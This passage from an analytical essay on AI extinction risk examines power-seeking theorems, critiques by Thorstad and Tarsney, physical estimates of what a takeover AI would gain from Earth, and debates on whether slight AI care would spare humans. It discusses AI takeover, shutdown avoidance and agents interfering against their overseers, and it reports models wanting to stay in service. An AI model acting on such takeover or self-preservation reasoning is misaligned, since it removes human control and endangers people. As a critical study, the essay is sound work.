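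This shows that nothing in a satisficer's goal rules out creating a maximiser, but not that the satisficer would create one. An ordinary plan that scores 81 is just as acceptable, so the outcome depends on which plan the satisficer finds first. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that such analogies simplify a deeper reason. They think a planner that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, stops, and avoids building anything that would push harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, which is weaker support than a proof.

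Some of today's models may have preferences that take few resources to satisfy. *the case for satiating cheaply satisfied ai preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the examples of models that want to have their behaviour reinforced by developers, to stay in service, or to keep a blog. The post recommends giving such models what they want, but warns that this would not be enough once AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity, because an AI with modest wants might still take control to make sure they were met.

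### What the power-seeking theorem counts

Researchers have also tried to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. The best-known result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in 2021). They use a standard model of decision-making in which the world has a finite number of states, the agent's actions move the world from one state to another, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning it always takes the actions that earn the most reward.

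A hypothetical robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle permanently in a workshop or a library. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward switches itself off in those two cases and stays on in the other four.

The theorem compares shuffled versions of a reward function, which assign the same rewards to different states. "Most" reward functions favour staying on in the sense that, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour staying on as favour switching off. The proof pairs these versions. Whenever a version makes "off" the best state, swapping the rewards of "off" and the workshop gives a version that makes the workshop best. Each version that favours switching off is therefore matched with a different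 version that favours staying on. Any versions that make the library best also favour staying on, so they can only add to that side.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns a total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and then stay in its choice forever, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

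When survival leaves more options open, the share of reward functions that favour it can become very large. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the guaranteed share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters in one of the earlier paper's small examples. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

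The theorem doesn't establish any of the four premises. It concerns perfect planners in small worlds they can see completely. Turner and colleagues prove that such planners tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. They state that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power, and note that designers choose rewards carefully instead of at random. Turner has since criticised the paper for treating reward as a trained system's goal, since training with a reward need not produce a system that pursues it.

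### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk run together three different claims:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
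- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, and he hopes for his monthly pay, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money and some power, and a few commit crimes for them, but almost nobody tries to rule the world, and many would not want to even if they could.

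The inequality g > c + wD distinguishes the three claims. Goal realisation means only that g is above zero. Goal pursuit means that, for agents, g often exceeds c + wD, at least when the harm D is modest. Catastrophic goal pursuit means that g still exceeds c + wD when D is the loss of everything people have. If w is zero, the size of D makes no difference, so an agent willing to do small harms for gain would also do enormous ones. Thorstad's challenge is therefore to show why w would be zero or negligible.

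The usual informal answer is that people will build misaligned AI. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial, as in a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that it outweighs everything else. He considers two ways training might produce such an AI.

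Designers can reward an AI for the wrong thing. Russell imagined people telling a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so it could run more trials. Thorstad thinks this fear applies to systems whose goals must be written as a simple formula. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, what it would do with the same instruction, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and said its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

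Systems can also learn a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere. One simple agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will continue, but he expects them to become rarer and narrower as systems train on a wider range of situations. He argues that no known example comes close to the failure that catastrophic goal pursuit requires.

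Thorstad's test of GPT-4o is weak evidence about what a model would do as an agent. The agents that Xie and colleagues tested often recognised a conflict and interfered anyway. But a model that breaks programs might still refuse to harm people, and Thorstad is right that small failures do not show that AI will give human life no weight.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad examined several theorems of this kind in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In 2026 he focuses on the one by Turner and colleagues and makes three objections.

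He argues that the theorem supports the wrong step of the argument. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try in the first place. In the theorem, power means only the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent might want in order to save whales, for example.

He also doubts that the danger would last. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same counting method most reward functions favour going there. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a clever AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then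 the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either.

His last objection concerns the shuffling. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first man could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffled versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Upbringing gave him his values, and training similarly shapes an AI's. The share of possible reward functions that favour some action is therefore weak evidence of the share of trained systems that would take it.

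I think the last two objections succeed against any attempt to derive a probability from the theorem. Counting goals gives a forecast only if training is about equally likely to produce each one, and nobody has shown that it is.

### How overwhelming power changes the argument

The best reply considers what happens when an AI could win almost complete control, instead of counting states. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, and assumes we know almost nothing about which outcomes they value. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one option offers everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If that option extends what the agent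 can do in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it.

Real choices seldom have this form, since most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. Which option gives the agent more power depends on its goal. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally does better by ruling it out, while an agent that likes only one outcome does better by raising its chance to 25%, since ruling out another would leave it at about 11%.

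The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent is close to absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can bring about the one it values most, so no other position could be better for it, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that we can learn a lot from instrumental convergence about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless seeking power has very large downsides or the AI already expects to do very well without it. We may learn little from it about AIs in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for total control.

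This answers part of Thorstad's argument. A bank robber risks prison for a limited sum, and a person who wants to rule the world has almost no chance of succeeding. An AI that satisfied premise 1 would face neither obstacle. The philosopher Nathan Sharadin made a related argument that extreme power need not serve a goal better than moderate power and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a far superior AI and that extreme power would help with many open-ended goals. The AI could also seek power without neglecting more direct methods, just as people can get both water and exercise even though they need water more urgently.

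They also consider whether an advanced AI might be a bundle of competing habits with no single goal to maximise. They reply that such a system could still plan, and that a planner would notice that power is useful. Some of the habits could themselves be dangerous if training had selected them for their usefulness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard the argument from instrumental convergence as credible but not established, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

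None of these replies shows that the AI would give people no weight. Near-absolute power would be as useful to an AI that wanted to protect everyone as to one that wanted paperclips. Tarsney also points out that power need not come at anyone's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. He does not claim that training gives AI anything like random goals, and he leaves open how hard alignment will be. The replies make it more plausible that a very capable AI would take control, but the case for human extinction still depends on premise 4.

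### The size of the Solar System

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development object that the Solar System is enormous, so a superintelligence would have no use for the small part of it that people need.

Yudkowsky answered with an analogy about Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is about $77, yet Arnault will not send $77 to whoever asks for it. Similarly, a superintelligence collecting all of the Sun's light would have slightly less for its own purposes if it left a gap for the Earth. Random giving would not help much either. Arnault could make about two billion gifts of $77, but he could spend $77 on far more than two billion things, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

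The analogy shows that great wealth does not by itself give an agent a reason to give up a small part of it. So even if the Earth is a tiny share of what an AI could have, it does not follow that the AI will leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky says that this is all he means the analogy to show, and that he is not claiming Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he would depends on whether he wants one.

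So the analogy doesn't show what a superintelligence would want. Many billionaires would pay $77 to save a stranger's life, because they care somewhat about strangers. In the inequality, a small gain g is still enough to lead an AI to use the Earth if it has no reason to hold back, but even a weak reason to protect the Earth could outweigh that gain. The smaller the gain, the more the argument depends on the AI having no such reason at all.

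## What the Earth could supply to a machine economy, and what sparing it would cost

How much an AI would gain from the Earth depends on what it takes. Living things hold very little energy by the standards of a large machine economy, one in which machines do the work and build more machines. The planet's capacity to shed heat and the sunlight that passes near it would be far more useful. Each of these gains can be compared with the share of its resources that an AI would give up by leaving humans or the Earth intact.

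### The energy in living matter

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argued that an AI would burn the biosphere for fuel because the extra energy would speed up whatever else it was doing. He recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, but warned that he had not done the calculation for years.

The calculation needs only a few numbers. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, drew on hundreds of studies and estimated that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. AlterNet's *Earth's battery running low* (2015) gives the energy in 1,000 billion tonnes of living carbon as about 35 zettajoules (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules), so 550 billion tonnes hold about 19. Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun, and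 the Earth presents a disc of 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres. That comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 15 zettajoules a day:

19 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.3 days

Bar-On and colleagues think the true amount of carbon could be 1.7 times higher or lower, which gives a range from under a day to just over two days. Soares's figure is therefore about eight times too high for the planet as a whole. Part of the difference comes from the ocean, which covers 71% of the surface but holds about 1% of the living carbon. The figure for land alone is nearly four days, and for a dense forest it could easily be ten.

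Nineteen zettajoules would still cover people's present energy use for about 30 years. The University of Georgia's *Earth's battery running low* reports that it would feed humanity for about 1,000 years if people could eat all of it. An AI whose economy was no bigger than today's might well find the forests worth burning, although roughly 230 billion tonnes of the carbon are in roots and underground microbes, which would be harder to collect. For an AI that had captured most of the Sun's output, this energy would be trivial, because the Sun gives out that much every 50 millionths of a second.

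Human bodies contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon. At the same rate of conversion, their energy equals 12 seconds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They would not be much use as raw material either, since the carbon in all living things makes up about one ten-billionth of the Earth's mass. An AI that was short of building material would have a much stronger reason to take apart the planet itself, which has 18 times the mass of Mercury, than to harvest what lives on it.

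### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. A planet loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it must grow warmer to radiate more. The Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if energy use kept growing as it was then, in less than two hundred years the heat people produced would rival the energy arriving from the Sun.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what such growth would do to an Earth-like planet. Their model rests on the radiation law, by which the power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If q is the waste heat divided by the sunlight the planet absorbs, and the planet starts at the Earth's average of 288 kelvins (15 °C), the warming is

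ΔT = 288 × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, an average of 238 watts per square metre. Waste heat from human energy use therefore warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap nearly 70 times as much heat.

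Repeated doubling changes this quickly.

| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 9 | 9% | 6 °C |
| 10 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 12 | 69% | 41 °C |
| 13 | 139% | 70 °C |

Balbi and Lingam identify two thresholds. A rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make global biodiversity collapse, according to simulations of how the loss of one species leads to the loss of others that depend on it. At about 42 °C, the atmosphere would become so moist that the planet could start to lose its water to space. Between the two, a warming of about 12 °C would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals to survive.

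Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grows by 1% a year, which doubles it every 70 years. At 2% a year, energy use would double nine times from today's level, reaching the 6 °C threshold, in a little over 300 years. A machine economy could grow much faster, because its factories could build more factories without waiting for people to grow up and learn a trade. If its energy use doubled every year, it would reach the threshold in nine years.

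These figures are rough because the model treats the Earth as a single surface with one temperature. It also leaves out changes that warming itself would cause, such as melting ice, so Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming. The amount of warming also depends on the energy source. Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, and add heat only by reflecting less light than the ground they cover. By the same formula, covering the entire planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C and leave no light for plants.

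An AI could avoid overheating the Earth by moving its industry into space. It might have its own reason to do so, since hot surroundings make machines harder to cool. But many machines work at temperatures that would kill a person, so the AI could tolerate far more heating than living things can. A sunshade in orbit could also offset the heat, but to cancel the waste heat of nine doublings, it would have to block about 9% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and plants would lose that light.

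### Collectors around the Sun

An AI that wanted much more energy than the Earth receives would have to collect it elsewhere. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors around the Sun that captures much of its light. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) described how a civilisation could build one to power the launch of space probes. They wanted to know how easily alien civilisations could have spread to Earth.

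Their plan takes Mercury apart. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space. Other machines take five years to turn half of that rock into mirrors and collectors. The collectors send power back to Mercury to speed up the mining, and a third of the sunlight they catch arrives as usable energy. They eventually cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, with an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres.

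On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The collecting area has to double about 55 times, or once every seven months on average. The starting size therefore hardly matters, since a project that began with a thousand square kilometres of panels would need only ten fewer doublings.

The schedule shows what known physics might allow if machines could do every step without human help, not a forecast of what will happen. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that the power beamed to Mercury would overheat it. If all the Sun's output reached the planet and turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvins to radiate it away, and the most heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000. The post estimates that the work would reach its heat limit after about two decades and then take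 decades to millennia longer.

This objection is sound, but there may be ways round it. The 31-year plan uses enough metal to make the mirrors half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the real mirrors to be films a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. The film alone would need only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, so the machines could stop long before they used up the planet. They could also mine asteroids, which are spread out and so easier to keep cool.

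A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would cut off the Earth's sunlight. The loss would come late, because the collectors would cover only a tiny part of the sphere for most of the construction. People might see almost no change for decades and then lose most of their daylight within a few years.

The Earth would freeze, as Soares predicted, if the AI sent the captured energy elsewhere, but the collectors would also give off heat. If they turned a third of the light into useful power and radiated the other two-thirds evenly in all directions as infrared, the Earth would receive about 900 watts per square metre of infrared in place of 1,360 watts of sunlight. It would reflect a much smaller share of the infrared than it does of sunlight, so it might absorb nearly as much energy as it does today. The Earth would then be dark but not necessarily frozen. Plants cannot use infrared for photosynthesis,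 so most familiar living things would still starve.

Placing the swarm beyond the Earth's orbit would leave the Earth in daylight but would still warm it. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that a swarm of solar panels at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by just under 3 °C. According to pv magazine, the panels would cover 22% of a sphere at that distance. A larger swarm would warm the Earth more, and Peters concludes that people would need some way to control the planet's temperature.

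### The size of the gap

An AI could also build its swarm close to the Sun and leave a gap for the Earth's light. The comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 comes from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, in which Yudkowsky puts the cost of such a hole at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's income. This is the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, and the figure is correct. The Earth's radius is 6,370 kilometres and its distance from the Sun is 150 million kilometres, so the share is

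6,370² ÷ (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

But a hole that size would be big enough only if the swarm were right next to the Earth or the Sun were a single point. The Sun is a disc 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light travels to the Earth from every part of it. The beam that needs to get through is as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as the Earth at the other. Mercury's average distance is 38.7% of the way along, where the beam's radius is

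0.613 × 696,000 + 0.387 × 6,370 ≈ 429,000 kilometres

A round gap of that radius takes up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere at Mercury's distance, about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. In the Arnault analogy, the request rises from $77 to about $2.3 million. If the AI left only the smaller gap, the Earth would get about a thirty-thousandth of its normal sunlight, and noon would be about as bright as half an hour after sunset.

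The gap would also have to follow the Earth around the Sun. Collectors at Mercury's distance orbit every 88 days, so they would keep drifting across it, and each would have to turn edge-on or move aside as it passed. A simpler design would leave a permanent empty band all the way round the sphere. The band would cost about 0.7% of the Sun's light, or $1.3 billion of Arnault's fortune. (Treating the Sun as a point would give 0.004%.)

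Better engineering could reduce this loss. Nearly all the light that passes through the gap misses the Earth, and a second set of collectors farther out could catch it. With enough of them, the loss would approach Yudkowsky's original figure. The exact number makes no difference to an indifferent AI, but it matters to one that cares a little, which would have to give up about 16 million times as much sunlight if the loss were 0.7% rather than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

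Keeping people alive would take far less if the Earth were not also kept as it is. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing food under lamps might take a hundred times as much power or more, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

### The cost of delay

An AI with ambitions beyond the Solar System might care more about lost time than lost sunlight. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, and each year some of them pass permanently out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched now at 99% of the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 13 billion light-years away. Waiting a year shortens that reach by roughly one light-year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share of the reachable universe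 lost is about

3 ÷ 13,000,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year

If the AI launched its probes a month later, it would lose about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the resources it could otherwise reach. That share is tiny, but it is billions of times more than the AI would lose by giving up the Sun for ever, because the probes could reach about four billion galaxies, each with billions of stars.

Ryan Greenblatt uses this kind of comparison in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would probably give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The one-month estimate is a judgement that depends on how much the AI's early industry needs the Earth. If that industry doubles every year and sparing people makes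 it 5% smaller at the start, every later stage arrives 27 days late. If sparing people halves its starting size, the delay is a year.

The cost also depends on what the AI spares. Greenblatt ranks three possibilities:

- **The Earth:** preserving the planet without catastrophic damage to its environment costs the most, though still probably less than a billionth of the AI's resources.
- **Human bodies:** the AI could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter, which would be cheaper.
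- **Uploads:** the AI could scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, perhaps for about a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt counts this as survival only if the people concerned would accept it on reflection.

Given this ranking, an AI that wanted only to keep people alive while giving up as little as possible would choose one of the two options that leave the rest of the biosphere unprotected.

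All these losses would be much larger for an impatient AI. If it values resources 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08% of everything it hopes to gain, about 40 million times as much as the loss of distant galaxies. Greenblatt adds that impatience might make an AI less interested in taking over, especially if much of the value would be gone by the time it succeeded.

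Competition could also increase what an AI loses by sparing the Earth. If several AIs are racing to expand and each doubles its industry every year, one that pauses for a month to protect people falls about 6% behind its rivals. An AI that waited alone might lose a large part of its share to the others, even though the group would lose almost nothing if they all waited. Unless they could agree to slow down, even AIs that preferred to spare the Earth might decide they would lose too much by doing so.

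## Whether a very small amount of care would be enough

Sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources a superintelligence could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about them only very slightly might still spare them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, made this argument to Soares in an online exchange in 2023. He was objecting to the confident claim that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended, would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. He still thought an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain effectively all power over the Earth, would be a serious mistake even if nobody died, and he put the chance that it would kill billions at about 50%.

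### Christiano's argument from human kindness

Christiano defined "kindness" as caring whether the weak creatures that happen to exist get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them. He argued that people spend much more than a millionth. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is a little over $100 million, and people spend far more than that on animal shelters and wildlife. People still eat cows despite this kindness, because they gain a good deal from doing so. But few people would kill a cow for a trivial gain, and a superintelligence might gain only a trivial amount from taking the Earth.

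Christiano thought that a trillionth of an AI's care might be enough to save people. Anyone confident that an AI would kill everyone must therefore be confident that it would be at least a million times less kind than people. He found that confidence strange, since humans are the only highly intelligent species so far.

He also saw reasons to expect some kindness in an AI. Human preferences are messy and varied, and if an AI's are too, there is a good chance that at least a trillionth of them will be kind. Training would hardly select against so little kindness, because spending a trillionth of an AI's effort on others barely affects its performance. Developers also train AI systems to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people well.

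Yudkowsky had replied with a list of about ten accidents that made people kind. For example, early humans needed to trade favours, tended to be allied with whoever lived nearby, and used their own feelings to work out what others felt. A machine would have a different history, so Yudkowsky thought it would almost certainly not be kind. But Christiano argued that if ten separate causes each made people a little kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and a different sort of mind would probably have a few of its own.

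He thought one objection was stronger. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were much less intelligent than people are now, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness were a handicap in enough of the training tasks, training would eventually remove it. Nobody knows how many tasks would penalize kindness. The human example also comes from a single species, so it is a better reason to avoid certainty than to accept any particular probability.

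### What a small weight buys

Whether a little care is enough depends on the form of an agent's preferences as well as on how much weight the agent gives to others. Suppose new machinery lets the plant on the river make one unit of product from each unit of water, and the fish need 10 units of water to survive. The computer now cares slightly about leaving them some. If the river supplies W units and the computer leaves y units for the fish, the plant makes W − y units of product.

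Suppose the computer's score counts each unit of product as 1 and each unit left for the fish as 0.01. Leaving a unit for the fish instead of turning it into product then lowers the score by 0.99, so the computer leaves none. It would do the same for any weight below 1.

The computer might give the most weight to the first unit of water it leaves in the river and less to each further unit. If its score is (W − y) + 4√y, where W is the river's total water and y is the amount left for the fish, it leaves 4 units. Beyond that, another unit would take more from the plant's part of the score than it would add to the fish's part. The computer leaves 4 units however large the river is, and that is too little to keep the fish alive.

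The computer might instead set aside a fixed share of the water, such as a thousandth. The fish would get too little from a small river and plenty from a large one.

| The computer's score | Left from 100 units | Left from 10,000 | Left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (W − y) + 0.01y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (W − y) + 4√y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.999 ln(W − y) + 0.001 ln y | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10√(W − y) + 0.1y | 0 | 7,500 | 997,500 |

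The table's last row uses the old machinery again, which makes less product from each extra unit of water than from the one before. Once the plant has drawn 2,500 units, the computer values another unit more for the fish than for production, so the fish get the rest. Wealth therefore helps the fish if the value the computer places on extra product falls faster than the value it places on giving them extra water.

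A computer could also care about whether the fish survive, but not about how much water they have. If it valued their survival at more than 10 units of product, it would leave exactly 10 units of water in a river of any size. This may be the best model of an AI that would prefer not to kill the people who already exist, since there is a fixed number of them and keeping them alive takes a roughly fixed amount of resources.

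Christiano measured kindness as a share of resources, so his argument applies to an AI that gives people a fixed share of what it has. If the AI were vastly rich, a tiny share would be enough to save them. Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault applies to an AI that gives people no weight, or to one for which their value per unit of energy is constant and lower than that of other uses. Greater wealth would not lead either of these AIs to spend resources on people. Soares was willing to suppose that an AI might set aside a small share, but doubted that the AI would spend it on what people want.

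### Caring in the wrong way

Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, those alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he did not think even humans are kind in Christiano's sense, because they care about others but also have ideas about how others should live. He might satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish for $5, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He thought people who met a young alien civilisation would probably also try to teach it something, rather than simply give it whatever it asked for.

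In the river example, the computer might set aside 10 units of water for "river life". If water lilies count as river life, and the computer gets more of what it likes from lilies than from fish, the lilies get all 10 units and the fish die. Soares thought an agent could easily end up giving nothing to something it cares about a little, because it may like something similar better.

Soares also pointed out that it is hard to say what satisfying someone's preferences means. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences, for example, would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. He thought that a superintelligence could work out what people would want on reflection, but that it might not care about that version of their wishes. He was not sure whether his confidence in all this was above 90%.

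In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with all of humanity's values at a low weight might eventually get round to people once it had satisfied its other wishes, whereas an AI with only some of those values might value curiosity and conservation but not flourishing people. They also imagine an AI that decides nearly all living things count equally as people, and so builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions, and some of their examples could be worse for people than no care at all.

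This is a strong objection to the hope that slight care would give people good lives. It is weaker as an argument that everyone would die, because people survive in several of the examples, though confined, altered or badly governed. Soares told Christiano that most people he meets would count it as death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran copies of their brains, so the two partly disagreed about what counts as survival.

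### Horses, pandas and parasites

Both sides draw on the history of human power over other species. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910 as cars replaced them. They argue that even fewer would be left if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride. They think that people could not stay useful to a superintelligence, which could do more with the matter and energy people use, so people would survive only if the AI cared about them in particular.

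The example also gives Christiano some support. People's fondness for horses helped keep them from dying out, although it did not prevent the collapse, and a similar fall in the human population would be the worst disaster in history. In the United States, horse numbers have roughly doubled since their low point around 1960, as more people could afford to keep a horse for pleasure. A fixed share of a growing budget would have the same effect. But breeders have also changed horses to suit riders, which is closer to what Soares fears.

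Conservation raises the same problem. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people campaign to save pandas but paid little attention to less appealing animals, such as the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog, before they died out. Many people would gladly get rid of the mosquitoes that spread malaria. With good enough technology, people might also alter the wasps and flies whose larvae eat their hosts alive, so that they lay their eggs in plants or anaesthetise the host. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly remove whatever it disliked about people, such as loneliness or music.

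The parasites are an unusual case, though. Most people want to change screwworm flies because they cause terrible pain, but few want to redesign robins. The analogy shows that a wish to preserve something may come with conditions, but it doesn't show whether an AI would see people more as pandas, robins or screwworms.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI took over. Extinction means that the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. Drastically changing people without their consent counts as killing them. The estimate has five steps:

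1. There is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because outside parties would pay it.
2. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail. The AI might be impatient, be caught in a race with rivals, or never get round to such a minor priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.
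3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, above one part in a thousand, which would probably overcome those problems. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%.
4. Some AIs might not want rapid industrial growth at all. Allowing for that, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at 25%, which includes a 15% chance of extinction.
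5. An AI that actively wanted people dead adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and killing during the takeover itself adds about 5.

The total chance of extinction is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. All the inputs are judgements, and no experiment supplied any of them.

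A reader who commented below the notes agreed with much of the reasoning but could not put the chance that an AI would care "even a little" above 10–15%. Most of that estimate came from possible dealings with aliens, and only about 1% from preferences the AI might pick up in training. The reader argued that giving a superintelligence real care for humans would take a great deal of successful alignment work, and that if people managed it, there would be no takeover.

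That argument goes too far. Under the inequality g > c + wD, an AI with a small positive w would still take control if it gained enough by doing so, and it could then spare people when that required little sacrifice. But the reader's lower guess is the main reason the two forecasts differ. Greenblatt thinks an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, so the reader's figure would put the chance of extinction at about 85% or more.

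The reader also described how slight care might work. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Eight billion lives are worth as much to it as eight million stars, so it would readily give up the Sun to save everyone. But if the four billion galaxies within reach have 100 billion stars each, they are worth 4 × 10²³ points, and a year's delay loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that total, or 8 × 10¹³ points. The AI would therefore accept a delay of less than an hour to save everyone, and would let them die if keeping them alive took a month, as Greenblatt thinks it might.

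### Whether intelligence would bring care

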